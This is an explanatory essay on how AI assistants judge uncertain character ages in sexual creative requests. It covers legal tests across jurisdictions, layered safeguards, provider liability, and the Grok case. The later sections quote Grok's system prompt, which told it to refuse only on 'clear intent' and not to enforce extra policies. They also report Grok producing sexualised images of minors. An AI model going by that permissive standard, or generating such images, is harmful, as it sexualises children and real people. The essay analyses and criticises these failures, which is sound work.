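# How AI assistants should handle sexual creative requests when a character's age is unclear

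## The problem and the terms needed to discuss it

AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude write fiction on request and play characters in conversation, and some assistants also make images. Some of these requests are romantic or sexual. Both companies forbid sexual content involving a minor, meaning anyone under 18, regardless of the local age of consent. This ban can be hard to apply because many requests don't state the characters' ages, or give an age that the rest of the request contradicts.

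Suppose an adult asks an assistant for a love scene between two characters and gives no age for either, but mentions that one of them is home from school for the holidays. Americans often say "school" when they mean university, so the character could be a 21-year-old student, but could also be 16. If the character is 16, writing the scene breaks a rule that allows no exceptions. If the character is 21, refusing denies an adult something that ordinary novels contain and hints that the assistant suspects them of wanting sexual content about a minor.

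The two characters are the depicted persons, the real or fictional people whom the requested content shows or describes. The school holiday is an age cue, which is any information in a request, conversation or image that bears on a depicted person's age.

### Three questions about one request

These requests raise three separate questions: how old the depicted person is, how old the user is, and whether the service permits adult sexual content at all. People often confuse them because the answer to any one can lead to a refusal, but each question requires different evidence and is prone to different errors.

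The user in the example is an adult, but that doesn't establish the character's age. Conversely, if a 15-year-old asks for a love scene between two people in their forties, the user's age is a problem even though the story contains no minors. Companies have separate measures for user age. Constantin (2026), in *ChatGPT for Teens*, reported that OpenAI was rolling out a version of ChatGPT without romantic language to every under-18 user it can detect, and OpenAI has written separate principles for how its models should treat teenagers. According to Anthropic's *Child safety guidance for developers*, the company's own consumer services are open only to adults. Outside developers who build on its models may serve minors if they add further safeguards. User age and depicted age are the same when users play themselves in a roleplay.

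Whether a service permits adult sexual content is a product decision. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for how its models should behave, puts sexual content involving minors in a separate category that is prohibited in every circumstance. A looser rule allows erotica in artistic, scientific and similar contexts. OpenAI has for some time explored an adult mode for ChatGPT, but Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), a column in a Brazilian newspaper, noted in September that the project had no launch date after repeated delays. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* bars sexually explicit content for all users.

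A service that bars explicit material still has to judge characters' ages, as the worked examples in the Model Spec help to show. When a user asks for a steamy story about two people on a train, the recommended answer keeps the sexual tension and leaves out the explicit detail. That is a sensible compromise for adults, but if one character were 16, the toned-down version would still sexualise a minor, so the assistant has to form a view of the characters' ages before choosing it. Where the request plainly involves a minor, the recommended answer declines and offers a related story with no sexual detail. The consequences for the user also differ. A request for explicit writing about adults may only be refused, whereas OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) describes banning accounts that try to obtain sexual stories about minors.

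### Stated age, apparent age and the missing birth date

The stated age of a depicted person is the age that a request, story or source work gives. The apparent age is how old the person would seem to a reasonable reader or viewer. The love scene gives no stated age, and the apparent age depends on one word. In other requests, the two ages conflict. For example, a story may give a character's age as 25 but describe someone who lives, talks and looks like a child, or a drawing may show an apparent adult who is in the middle years of secondary school in the source work.

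A real person in a photograph has an actual age, which a document could in principle establish even if the platform doesn't know it. A fictional character has only the age that writers give it. A novel may state an age, a film adaptation may change it, and a fan may set a new story ten years later. A character described only as home from school is neither 16 nor 21 until someone writes an age down.

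Generated images have the same gap. *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (2024), guidelines that the child-protection organisation Thorn wrote with All Tech Is Human and several AI companies, includes wholly generated pictures in its definition of AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The word "minor" in that definition therefore has to apply to figures who have no date of birth. Whether such a figure counts as a minor has to be judged from how the picture looks and what the surrounding words convey, and legal systems differ on which of these counts and how much.

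Fiction has no answer key, so anyone measuring an assistant's errors on it has to ask people to label the material under an agreed definition, then count how often the assistant departs from their labels. When careful readers disagree, the error rate depends on the labelling rule as well as the assistant. An accuracy figure for ambiguous fiction therefore means little without an account of who labelled the material and what they had to decide.

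Organisations define two further terms differently. Thorn uses child sexual abuse material (CSAM) only for images or videos of sexually explicit conduct involving a minor. Its broader term, child sexual exploitation material (CSEM), also covers grooming messages and text promoting sexual interest in children. A written love scene would therefore not be CSAM under Thorn's definition, whatever the characters' ages. Company rules do cover written scenes. Anthropic forbids sexualising minors "including in fictional settings or via roleplay with the model", and OpenAI's ban also covers fictional minors. Laws and policies differ on how much generated or drawn material counts as CSAM.

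### The four outcomes

Suppose we know the agreed reading of a request, and the service permits the content when everyone in it is an adult. Under that reading, either everyone is an adult or someone is a minor. The assistant either allows or refuses the request, so there are four possible results.

| | The assistant allows the request | The assistant refuses the request |
|---|---|---|
| **Every depicted person is an adult** | Correct | Mistaken: false positive |
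| **A depicted person is a minor** | Mistaken: false negative | Correct |

The terms "false positive" and "false negative" come from the study of detection, where a "positive" is a finding that the thing sought is present, in this case a minor. A false positive occurs when the system mistakes a permitted request involving only adults for one involving a minor and refuses it. A false negative occurs when the system allows content that sexualises a minor because it treats everyone involved as an adult. The two errors do very different kinds of harm, which affects how cautious a system should be.

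The first definition includes the word "permitted" to exclude refusals that have nothing to do with age. If a service bars explicit content for everyone, an assistant that declines an explicit scene between two 40-year-olds for that reason has not misjudged their ages. Counting such refusals as false positives would make the assistant's judgement of age look worse than it is.

Two ratios summarise performance over many cases. Precision is the share of flagged items that really belong to the category:

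precision = true positives / (true positives + false positives)

Recall is the share of items in the category that the system managed to flag:

recall = true positives / (true positives + false negatives)

Precision can rise while recall stays about the same, as a recent product shows. In November 2026 OpenAI released a tool that detects CSAM in images. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) gave the company's estimate that, among images users upload, the new tool would flag 48% fewer than the existing one while finding roughly the same number of abusive images. For every 100 images the old tool flags, the new one would flag 52, with about as many true positives. Precision therefore rises by a factor of 1/0.52, or about 1.9, which fits the company's statement that a flagged image was about twice as likely to contain abuse. Recall barely changes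 relative to the old tool, but its absolute level can't be calculated from these figures because they leave out abusive images that both tools missed.

Two of the early testers reported figures that aren't directly comparable, because the first measures precision and the second measures recall. At fal, reviewers confirmed 72% of the tool's high-confidence flags as previously unknown CSAM. SafetyKit found that the tool detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children. All of this concerns images, mostly ones that people upload, so it doesn't provide an error rate for an assistant reading a love scene with one ambiguous word in it.

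### Where a system can act

Several mechanisms may contribute to a refusal that the user sees as one decision. OpenAI's *Protecting Children in the Age of Generative AI* (2026) describes safety in this area as a layered approach. A deployed system can have safeguards on the training data, the request, the output, and the account, and can also rely on the model's own judgement.

Training data is the text and imagery from which a model learns. OpenAI removes CSAM and CSEM from it to make the model less likely to learn to produce such material. Thorn warns that a model trained on both adult sexual content and innocent pictures of children may be able to combine the two. It therefore advises developers of open-source models to keep depictions of children out of image, video and audio datasets that contain adult sexual content. Thorn also acknowledges that cleaning the data too thoroughly may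 make a model worse at unrelated tasks. Cleaning limits what a model can produce, but it does little to resolve the ambiguous school holiday request, which depends on how one sentence is interpreted.

The model has to use its own judgement to make that reading. Developers train models to refuse sexual content about minors, and they set out their aims in a behaviour specification, a written account of how the model should act, such as OpenAI's Model Spec. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the document as a target that is usually up to three months ahead of current models, so the specification is better evidence of what the developer intends than of what the model will do on a given day. The article also stresses that a model can rely only on what is observable in the current interaction. The model can connect the love scene with an age the user mentioned much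 earlier in the conversation, but it generally can't tell whether the user is a working novelist or what safeguards exist elsewhere in the product.

Checks on the request and on the output usually rely on a classifier, a model that scores text or images for a category, such as sexual content or characters who appear to be minors. The operator decides how to act on a given score. Anthropic runs classifiers on both prompts and completions. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind*, a guide for outside developers, describes a moderation tool with a category for sexual content involving people under 18. Developers can use its results to block content, send it to a human reviewer or act against an account. That category works only on text, so a service that generates pictures needs another way to judge apparent age.

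A check on the request can stop a plainly prohibited one before the model writes anything. But the model adds names, settings and histories that weren't in the request, so a request with no age cue can produce a scene with a teenager in it. Only a check on the output would catch that. Another common tool, hash matching, compares uploaded files with digital fingerprints of known CSAM. It works well for material already in circulation, but it can't detect a newly written story because there is no existing fingerprint to match.

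Account review examines a user's conduct over time and involves human reviewers. According to OpenAI's 2025 account of its child-safety work, its expert staff review material only after a classifier has flagged possible abuse. OpenAI credits human review with reducing false positives, which makes sense because a reviewer can read the whole story and see that a student character is 21. Human review does much less to reduce false negatives, because reviewers never see conversations that weren't flagged.

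The consequences of a flag vary widely. Anthropic may warn a user, limit access or end it, though it says that running into a block "does not by itself indicate a violation". Newsroom America reported that when ChatGPT detects an attempt to find abusive material, OpenAI's new measures show a warning, remove the conversation and pause access for 24 hours, with heavier steps for repeated violations. False positives all fall in the same cell of the table, but losing an account affects a user very differently from receiving a polite refusal.

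Adding layers of checks lets fewer prohibited requests through but blocks more permitted ones. For example, if either of two checks can block a request, and each independently misses 10% of prohibited requests and wrongly blocks 2% of permitted ones, then only 1% of prohibited requests get past both (0.1 × 0.1), but nearly 4% of permitted requests are blocked (1 − 0.98 × 0.98). Real checks are seldom independent. A word that is ambiguous to the model is probably ambiguous to the classifier too, so when a character's age is unclear, a second check is likely to add less protection than in this example.

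Developers look for the remaining gaps through red-teaming, which is structured adversarial testing meant to find failures before others do. Creating or possessing CSAM is a crime in the United States, and OpenAI points out that this makes it illegal to red-team a model with such material, even if it is simulated. Testers therefore use a lawful proxy, a legal test that stands in for one whose output would be illegal to create or hold. For example, Thorn suggests assessing separately whether an image model can produce adult sexual content and whether it can depict children, and treating strong ability at both as a warning.

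## How the law treats people who appear to be under 18

Courts had to decide how to treat depicted people of unclear age long before AI assistants existed, in cases about drawings, computer graphics and adult actors who looked young. Legislatures have settled the question in different ways. Some laws depend on whether a real child took part in making the image. Others depend on how old the depicted person looks, often with a further test of obscenity or offensiveness. Most of the laws below set the age limit at 18, so they differ mainly in whose impression of age counts and whether they cover drawings or text.

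### The United States

In 1996 Congress extended the federal ban on child pornography (the term American statutes still use for CSAM) beyond pictures of real minors to any image that "is, or appears to be, of a minor engaging in sexually explicit conduct". A trade association for the adult entertainment industry challenged the change, and the US Supreme Court struck down the "appears to be" wording in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002).

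Their reasoning depended on why American law treats CSAM differently from other sexual material. In *New York v. Ferber* (1982) the Court had let states ban it without proving that it was obscene, because making it abuses a child and each copy is a lasting record of the abuse. An image made without any child has no such connection to abuse. The government could still ban such an image if it was obscene, meaning that it appeals to a prurient interest in sex, is patently offensive by community standards, and lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. The 1996 wording required none of this, so it threatened serious work about teenage sexuality. The Court gave film versions of *Romeo and Juliet* as an example.

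The government also argued that virtual images help abusers groom children, encourage abuse, sustain the market for real material and make real cases harder to prove. The Court rejected all four arguments. It rejected the last because the government may not suppress lawful speech in order to suppress unlawful speech.

Congress responded in 2003 with two narrower provisions. The first is the current definition of child pornography in section 2256(8) of the federal criminal code, title 18 of the US Code. As reproduced on CustomsMobile, an online copy of the Code, the definition covers images made using a real minor, images altered so that an identifiable minor seems to take part, and digital images that are "indistinguishable" from those of a real minor. Under the official text on govinfo, an image is "indistinguishable" if an ordinary person viewing it would conclude that it shows an actual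 minor, and the term does not cover drawings, cartoons, sculptures or paintings. A lifelike generated picture can therefore meet the definition on appearance alone, but section 2252A(c) gives many defendants a defence if they prove that no actual minor was used.

The second provision, section 1466A, applies to obscene images of minors in sexually explicit conduct in any medium, including drawings and cartoons. The minor doesn't have to exist. The section gives no test for deciding whether an invented figure is under 18, so the jury decides. Defendants have gone to prison over drawings under this section. In their *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026), a request for Supreme Court review, the lawyers Hall and Carpenter describe a client convicted under it for a hand-drawn cartoon that depicted no real person. The federal appeals court for the Eighth Circuit had upheld the conviction, reasoning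 that the First Amendment doesn't protect obscene images, whether the children in them are real or fictional.

The leading case on generated images is the Seventh Circuit's *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg* (2026). Prosecutors allege that Anderegg used the image generator Stable Diffusion on his own laptop to make realistic sexual images of young children, and that he sent some to a minor. They concede that none of the images in the charges depicts an actual child. They charged him under section 1466A with producing, distributing and possessing obscene images and with transferring them to someone under 16. The trial judge dismissed only the possession charge, and the appeals court upheld that decision on 25 August 2026.

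The court relied on *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), which protects the possession of obscene material at home. *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990) had made an exception for images of real children, and the government wanted a similar one for generated images. The court found that the Supreme Court had already rejected the government's reasons in *Ashcroft* (full opinion reproduced in LAW.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg*, 2026). The judges expressed misgivings about applying a 2002 precedent to current image generators, but held that only the Supreme Court could change it. Two of them added an argument the government hadn't made, that if image models learn from real abuse material, demand for generated images might increase demand for real abuse material. Calvert (2026), in *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must*, also called on the Supreme Court to clarify the law.

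A company that runs a hosted assistant can't rely on the right to possess such images, because that right belongs to someone keeping material at home. A hosted assistant produces images and sends them to people, and the charges of production, distribution and transfer still stand. The case also offers little guidance on ambiguous ages, because the government describes the figures in Anderegg's images as prepubescent and the appeal didn't depend on how old they looked.

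Both provisions cover only visual depictions, so American law has no apparent-age test for prose. Written stories can still be prosecuted under general obscenity law, but a prosecutor would have to show that the work as a whole was obscene. In *United States v. Whorley* (2008), another federal appeals court upheld convictions that rested partly on text-only emails.

### The United Kingdom

British law gives appearance a much larger role. The Protection of Children Act 1978 covers photographs and "pseudo-photographs" that look like them. For other images, such as drawings, section 62 of the Coroners and Justice Act 2009 makes it an offence in England, Wales and Northern Ireland to possess a "prohibited image of a child". The image must be pornographic, must be grossly offensive or otherwise obscene, and must either show one of a list of sexual acts or focus on particular parts of the child's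 body.

Under section 65 of the same Act, a court must treat an image as one of a child if "the impression conveyed by the image is that the person shown is a child". This applies even if some of the physical characteristics shown "are not those of a child", as long as the predominant impression is of a child. An artist therefore can't take a childlike figure outside the law by giving it one or two adult features. The section also covers imaginary children.

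The section refers to the impression the image conveys and doesn't mention captions or an age given in a source work. Context matters more in deciding whether the image is pornographic. If a picture belongs to a series that tells a story, the court considers the whole series, so a panel that would be pornographic on its own may not count as pornographic within the story. None of this applies to prose, although the Obscene Publications Act 1959 can cover publishing obscene writing.

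Parliament has since added a test that does take account of accompanying words. The Home Office's *Crime and Policing Bill* (2026), a government memorandum from April, describes a new offence of possessing or publishing realistic pornography in which someone appears to be, or to be pretending to be, under 16. A reasonable person would have to think the people shown were real, and would judge their age from the image and any accompanying sound or information. Pretence doesn't count if it would be "fanciful" to think the person was really under 16 in the way pretended. LGfL's *What does the Crime and Policing Act 2026 mean for schools* confirms that the Act as passed criminalises pornography of adults roleplaying as children under 16. An actor's real age therefore doesn't by itself settle whether the pornography is illegal, but people who took part have a defence if everyone shown was in fact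 16 or over and the act involved no non-consensual harm.

### Canada and Australia

Section 163.1 of Canada's Criminal Code covers both pictures and prose. Its definition of "child sexual abuse and exploitation material", the term used since 2025, includes visual representations of a person who "is or is depicted as being" under 18 and engaged in explicit sexual activity. In *R v Sharpe* (2001), the Supreme Court of Canada held that this "person" may be imaginary, so drawings count. It also held that the test is objective, so courts must consider whether a reasonable observer would perceive the person in the representation as under 18, whatever the author or owner intended.

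*Sharpe* mainly concerned whether a ban on private possession violated freedom of expression. The Court upheld the ban but read two exceptions into it. One protects written or visual material that a person creates alone and keeps solely for personal use. The other protects recordings of lawful sexual activity that the holder made or appears in, and keeps for private use. A commercial assistant fits neither exception because it creates material for somebody else.

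When the Supreme Court of Canada decided *R. v. Sharpe* in 2001, the Criminal Code's child pornography section covered writing only if it advocated or counselled sexual offences against minors. In 2005 Parliament added written material whose dominant characteristic is the description, for a sexual purpose, of sexual activity with a person under 18 that would be an offence. A single scene may not be the dominant characteristic of a long novel, but it often makes up nearly all of the text when a user asks an assistant for one scene. The Code allows a defence for a legitimate purpose such as art, education or medicine, if the material doesn't pose an undue risk of harm to minors.

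Under Canadian law, someone charged with making a visual representation can't defend themselves just by saying they believed the person in it was an adult. They must have taken all reasonable steps to find out the person's age and to ensure that an adult wasn't depicted as a minor. Parliament wrote the rule for human makers, and nobody can check the age of an invented figure, but the second duty is easy to adapt to image generation. The system would check how old the figure looks before releasing the picture.

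Australia's federal Criminal Code covers similar material but words the test differently. Section 473.1 defines child abuse material to include depictions of a person, or a representation of a person, in a sexual pose or activity if the person "is, or appears to be" under 18. For written descriptions, the test is whether the person "is, or is implied to be" under 18. Both kinds of material meet the definition only if reasonable people would regard them as offensive in all the circumstances, and a court considers any literary, artistic or educational merit. In *McEwen v Simmons* (2008), a New South Wales judge upheld convictions over sexual cartoons of the children from *The Simpsons* and rejected the argument that a cartoon figure couldn't be a "person".

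The word "implied" in Australian law suits ambiguous prose better than any wording in the British or American statutes. If a story describes a character as home from school for the holidays but never states an age, an Australian court would have to decide what the story as a whole implies about the character's age.

### The European Union

EU directives on criminal law set minimum rules that each member state writes into its own law. Directive 2011/93/EU covers sexual material that visually depicts a child, meaning anyone under 18, or "any person appearing to be a child", as well as realistic sexual images of a child. Member states may exempt pictures of a person who looked like a child but was an adult at the time. The definition doesn't cover prose or drawings that aren't realistic, although national laws may go further.

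The European Commission proposed a replacement directive in February 2024. It would widen the last category to realistic "images, reproductions or representations", to account for generated material, and would add manuals, in any form including text, on how to commit abuse. Because the proposal kept the word "realistic", it wouldn't by itself require every member state to ban cartoons. The Council, which represents national governments, adopted its negotiating position in December 2024, and the European Parliament followed in June 2025.

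The details can vary within the EU. Mojica-Hanke, Goger and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* that in Germany, a user who generates artistic, unrealistic images commits no offence if they don't intend to disseminate them. Publishing the same images may be a crime.

### One drawing under each test

Suppose the caption on a sexually explicit drawing of a single character says that the character is an adult, but most viewers would take the figure for a child. Nobody used a real child to make the drawing, and nobody would mistake it for a photograph.

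| Law | How a court decides age | Drawings covered? | Written text covered? | Result for this drawing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **US, section 2256(8)** | A real minor's involvement, or an ordinary viewer's belief that a digital image shows one | Not under the "indistinguishable" test | No | Outside the definition |
| **US, section 1466A** | The jury judges the depiction | Yes, if obscene | No, but general obscenity law may apply | An offence to produce or distribute if the jury finds that it depicts a minor and is obscene |
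| **UK, 2009 Act** | The impression that the image conveys | Yes, if also pornographic and obscene | No, but obscenity law may apply to publication | An image of a child despite the caption, and an offence to possess if the other conditions are met |
| **Canada, section 163.1** | A reasonable observer's perception | Yes | Yes, in defined cases | Probably covered, subject to the defence for art and other legitimate purposes |
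| **Australia, section 473.1** | Whether the person appears, or in text is implied, to be under 18 | Yes, if offensive | Yes, if offensive | Probably covered if reasonable people would find it offensive |
| **EU, 2011 directive** | Whether a person appears to be a child, or a realistic image shows one | Only realistic ones | No | No duty on member states to ban it |

The laws differ first in how they treat drawings. Section 2256(8) and the EU directive exclude the drawing because it is unrealistic, so the caption doesn't matter. The other four laws can cover a drawing, and under them the caption offers little protection. A British court looks at the impression the image gives. A Canadian court could consider the caption as part of what a reasonable observer sees, but the artist's intention isn't decisive, and a caption carries little weight if the figure plainly looks like a child.

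The results are harder to predict in the reverse case, where the figure looks adult but the caption says 16. The British test for drawings would probably not treat this as an image of a child, since the impression conveyed is of an adult. A prosecutor would have a stronger argument under the Canadian phrase "depicted as being", because the caption is one way of depicting someone as 16. Either a character's stated age or apparent age can therefore create legal risk, depending on the country.

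### What providers risk

Most of these laws are aimed at people who make, share or keep the material. The law is less settled on whether the company behind the model is also liable. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues studied this question under German law. They started with a scenario in which a user deliberately generates realistic CSAM with a downloaded model, then varied the details. Legal scholars and public prosecutors who specialise in cybercrime separately analysed each version, then resolved their differences in discussion.

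They conclude that the user is the main offender, and that the person responsible for the model may be guilty of aiding and abetting. German criminal law applies only to individuals, so in a company that person would be its legal representative. A prosecutor has to prove intent, not just carelessness, but it can be enough that the person foresaw the crime and accepted the risk.

Much therefore depends on what a provider's conduct shows about its state of mind. State-of-the-art safeguards make a charge of aiding and abetting unlikely if they reduce the risk to a level the law tolerates, while weak or missing safeguards may show that the provider accepted the risk. A downloadable model is judged by the safeguards in place when the user downloads it. The provider of a hosted service must keep its safeguards up to date, because each request is a new moment of access. Terms of use that forbid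 CSAM do not protect the provider, and Mojica-Hanke and colleagues warn that a prosecutor could even cite them as evidence that it had foreseen the misuse. Advertising a model for nudity can also help to prove intent.

Liability can grow after the image exists. A provider that stores illegal images without knowing it isn't automatically liable, but it must act without delay once it finds out. If it knowingly lets users share them, it may be guilty of aiding their distribution, and if it knowingly sells data that contains them, prosecutors could charge it as a main offender. (Duties to report such material are a separate matter.)

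No court has tested this analysis, and it only partly fits ambiguous requests. The study assumes a user who intends to make CSAM. Under German law, aiding and abetting requires another person's intentional offence, and a user who innocently asks for a picture of a student may not have committed one. The analysis also relies mainly on section 184b of the German code, which protects children under 14, while a neighbouring section covers ages 14 to 17. A provider probably faces more legal risk from failing to correct a known pattern of misjudged pictures than from a single one.

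The UK targets specialised tools. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence, with a maximum sentence of five years, to make, adapt, possess or supply a "thing" made or adapted for creating child sexual abuse images. A thing includes a program or a service, and the images include the drawn ones that section 62 prohibits. The offence applies to companies, and to directors and managers who consent to it or connive at it. It didn't take effect when the Act passed and needs a starting date. The government's factsheet says the offence "will not criminalise AI developers" and is aimed at people who optimise models for abuse. The statute doesn't contain that assurance, though a general-purpose assistant with serious safeguards is hard to describe as made or adapted for this use.

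The EU has gone further by regulating the product itself. Since 2 December 2026, its AI Act has banned AI-generated child sexual abuse material and "nudification" apps, which use AI to turn pictures of clothed people into fake nudes, as the European Commission announced in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). An amendment that took effect in July added the ban, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). For companies, this closes a gap that the German study identified, because the AI Act fines businesses. The maximum fine for prohibited practices is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

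### Why a global service goes beyond each law

A company could in principle follow the law of the country each user is in, but it would have to know where every user was, and another country's law might still apply. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues point out that German prosecutors can pursue CSAM offences committed abroad, even when no German took part. A story written lawfully for a user in one country can also reach readers in another within seconds.

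The simplest way to comply everywhere is to combine the broadest part of each law. The combined rule would cover prose, as Canadian and Australian law do, and set the age at 18, as nearly all the laws do. It would also follow the UK rule that a childlike impression outweighs a few adult features. This combination is stricter than any of the individual laws because it leaves out their limits. American law prohibits drawings only if they are obscene, Australian law covers only offensive material, and Canadian law excuses work with a legitimate artistic purpose.

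A service has good reason to leave those limits out. A jury can spend days reading the whole work and hearing expert witnesses before it decides whether the work is obscene or has serious value, while an assistant has a few seconds and perhaps three sentences about a story that hasn't been written yet. As a result, the service will turn away some writers whose work a court would have protected, such as a novelist writing seriously about a first relationship at 17. The First Amendment gives them no remedy because it restricts the government, so a private company can refuse.

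## Writing the rule for uncertain ages

A company that decides to be stricter than the law still has to tell its assistant what to do. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, all ban sexual content that involves minors. That ban is easier to write than a rule for characters whose age is unclear. OpenAI and Anthropic give little guidance on that case in their published rules, while xAI told Grok to lean towards permission.

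### What OpenAI and Anthropic have published

OpenAI's Model Spec gives every instruction a level of authority. Root rules, which include the ban on sexual content involving minors, come first, and no user, developer or OpenAI system message can override them. OpenAI's system-level rules come next, then developers' instructions, then users' instructions. Guidelines come last, and context alone can override them. For example, a request to talk like a realistic pirate overrides the guideline against swearing.

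The ban is also broader than OpenAI's other content restrictions. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, summarises an earlier edition in which sexual content involving minors was the only category OpenAI prohibited outright. Other risky material, such as sensitive personal data, was only restricted, so the model could still translate or rework it if the user had supplied it. OpenAI didn't allow even that for sexual content involving minors. An assistant asked to polish or translate someone else's love scene therefore has to judge the characters' ages in a text it didn't write.

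The ban covers fiction but allows accounts of abuse and non-graphic educational discussion. A survivor can describe what happened to them, and a teacher can plan a sexual health lesson for 14-year-olds. Both cases clearly involve minors, so the exceptions depend on how the assistant treats the subject, not on anyone's age.

OpenAI's worked example involves a character who is plainly a minor, so it shows how to decline but not how to judge an unclear age. The Model Spec tells the model to default to inaction when two root rules conflict, but an unclear age involves only one root rule and a missing fact. The Model Spec also recommends clarifying questions when the right action depends on assumptions about what the user wants. Asking for the character's age helps if an honest user forgot to mention it, but the model still has to decide how far to trust the stated age.

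A small change in the model's estimate of a character's age can move a request from OpenAI's flexible rule on erotica to an absolute ban.

Anthropic's Usage Policy sets rules for the people who use its models. Its child-safety clauses apply to every customer and every use, and define a minor as anyone under 18 "regardless of jurisdiction". Users may not sexualise minors in fiction or roleplay, promote paedophilic relationships, or engage in grooming, which includes generating content designed to impersonate a minor. Anthropic reports the CSAM it detects to the authorities. None of these clauses gives a way to decide whether an invented character is under 18.

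Anthropic also bars explicit content about adults, so under its policy an unclear age matters mainly in milder requests, such as a flirtation or a scene that ends before any sex. How the policy applies to these depends largely on the word "sexualize", which it doesn't define. A first kiss between two 15-year-olds in a school story need not sexualize them, but it would if it were written to arouse the reader.

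A rule for the model has to include a way of judging a character's age, which a rule for users can omit because users generally know whom they have in mind.

### The Grok case

xAI put its way of judging into Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator places ahead of every conversation. The GitHub user pre63, in *Safety Instructions*, posted a copy that dates from December 2025 at the latest. In it, xAI forbids helping with CSAM, "including any fictional depictions". But it tells the model to refuse only when a query shows "clear intent" to do something on the forbidden list. It also tells the model to assume good intent and to avoid worst-case assumptions without evidence, and gives the example that "'teenage' or 'girl' does not necessarily imply underage".

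That example is true but incomplete. Adults call themselves girls, and a 19-year-old is a teenager. An assistant that refused every request containing either word would refuse many acceptable ones, which xAI probably wanted to prevent. The next example on its list, that AI-generated invoices aren't necessarily fraudulent, is also a caution against needless suspicion. But "teenage" is less ambiguous than "girl". Five of the seven teenage years, 13 to 17, are below 18, so without other evidence the word suggests a minor. A balanced instruction would have told the model to look for more evidence that the person was a minor or an adult, but xAI warned it only against assuming that someone was a minor.

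A deeper flaw in the "clear intent" standard is that it concerns the user's purpose, while the uncertainty concerns the depicted person's age. A request can show clear intent to sexualise a minor only if the depicted person is clearly a minor. Whenever the age is unclear, the intent is unclear too, so a model that followed the standard literally would answer the request.

xAI also gave the model no way to rank these instructions. The ban and the advice to assume good intent both belong to a block with the highest priority, and xAI didn't specify which should win if they conflict. Another line in the block tells the model not to enforce "additional content policies", which could discourage any extra caution that the model had learned in training.

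The same standard appears in the company's formal safety documents. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), dated 31 December, deals mainly with weapons and cyberattacks, but it describes declining requests that show "clear intent" to commit seriously harmful crimes as the company's "most basic safeguard". The June edition, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), kept the phrase.

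Grok has an account on the social network X, where users can ask it to alter a photograph and it posts the result as a reply. Common Sense Media (2026), a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, found that people had used the account to make sexually explicit deepfakes, including some of children and teenagers, since the summer of 2025. The problem grew sharply in late December, when Grok apparently began granting large numbers of requests to modify pictures that other people had posted (Fortune, 2026). Bloomberg Law's *Grok Makes Sexual Images of Kids as Users Test AI Guardrails* (2026) reported on 2 January that Grok had published images of minors in minimal clothing, apparently violating xAI's acceptable use policy.

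Estimates of the scale differ. The nonprofit AI Forensics examined 20,000 images that Grok generated between 25 December and 1 January. Fortune reported that about 400 of them (2%) showed someone who appeared to be 18 or younger, including 30 that showed young or very young women or girls in bikinis or transparent clothes. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, used a statistical model to estimate that 65% of Grok's images, or just over three million, were sexualised pictures of men, women or children, according to The New York Times (2026). Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, cites the same group in putting the number of CSAM images at 23,000 or more.

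These counts aren't interchangeable. AI Forensics judged age by appearance and included people who looked 18, which would make them adults. Its 30 images were 0.15% of its sample. The campaign group's 23,000 images were 0.5% of an implied total of about 4.6 million, more than three times AI Forensics' share. The difference may reflect the dates or definitions used as much as Grok's behaviour. Definitions of CSAM also differ on whether they include a picture of a minor in minimal clothing.

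X's safety team responded that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. Salvaggio (2026) objected in *Why Musk is Culpable in Grok's Undressing Disaster* that this treats Grok as a neutral tool. xAI chose the training data, wrote the system prompt and built a service that publishes its output automatically. Grok also marked some images as unsuitable for work but let users click through to them, although xAI could have used the same detection to block them. The current terms on xAI's website, SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy*, still put much of the responsibility on users, who may use the service freely if they obey the law, avoid harming others and "respect our guardrails".

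The investigations began quickly. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom (2026), opened a case against X on 12 January. Three days later it noted X's claim to have stopped the Grok account from creating intimate images of people, and it welcomed the change but kept the case open. The law firm CMS noted in *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes* that the UK Information Commissioner's Office had also started an investigation, and The New York Times listed inquiries in India, Malaysia and the United States. On 26 January the EU opened a case under its Digital Services Act, a law on the duties of online platforms. The central question, according to the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), was whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its service.

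Neither case had produced a decision by early December 2026. The British case now covers only X's duties to protect people from illegal content, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), last updated in October. Ofcom had discovered that accounts without an age check could sometimes reach pornography on X, but it set that part of the case aside without making findings after X fixed the problem. If Ofcom finds a breach, it can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The EU case was still open on 3 December, when Vergnolle described it as a test of whether the Act can be enforced at all.

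Private claims have also followed. In *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok*, Stanciuc (2026) reported in July that after Grok made sexualised images of the Labour MP Jess Asato, she wanted a court order requiring xAI to build permanent safeguards into Grok.

Vergnolle found that none of the three annual risk reports X has produced under the Act assessed Grok. Where the reports dealt with protecting minors, they focused mostly on checking users' ages and on minors' access to the platform, and X classed the spread of CSAM as a "low risk item". X paid far less attention to the ages of people in images, a gap that matters for anyone writing a rule.

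### Whether the wording caused the failures

The evidence isn't enough to conclude that one careless sentence in a system prompt produced the images of minors.

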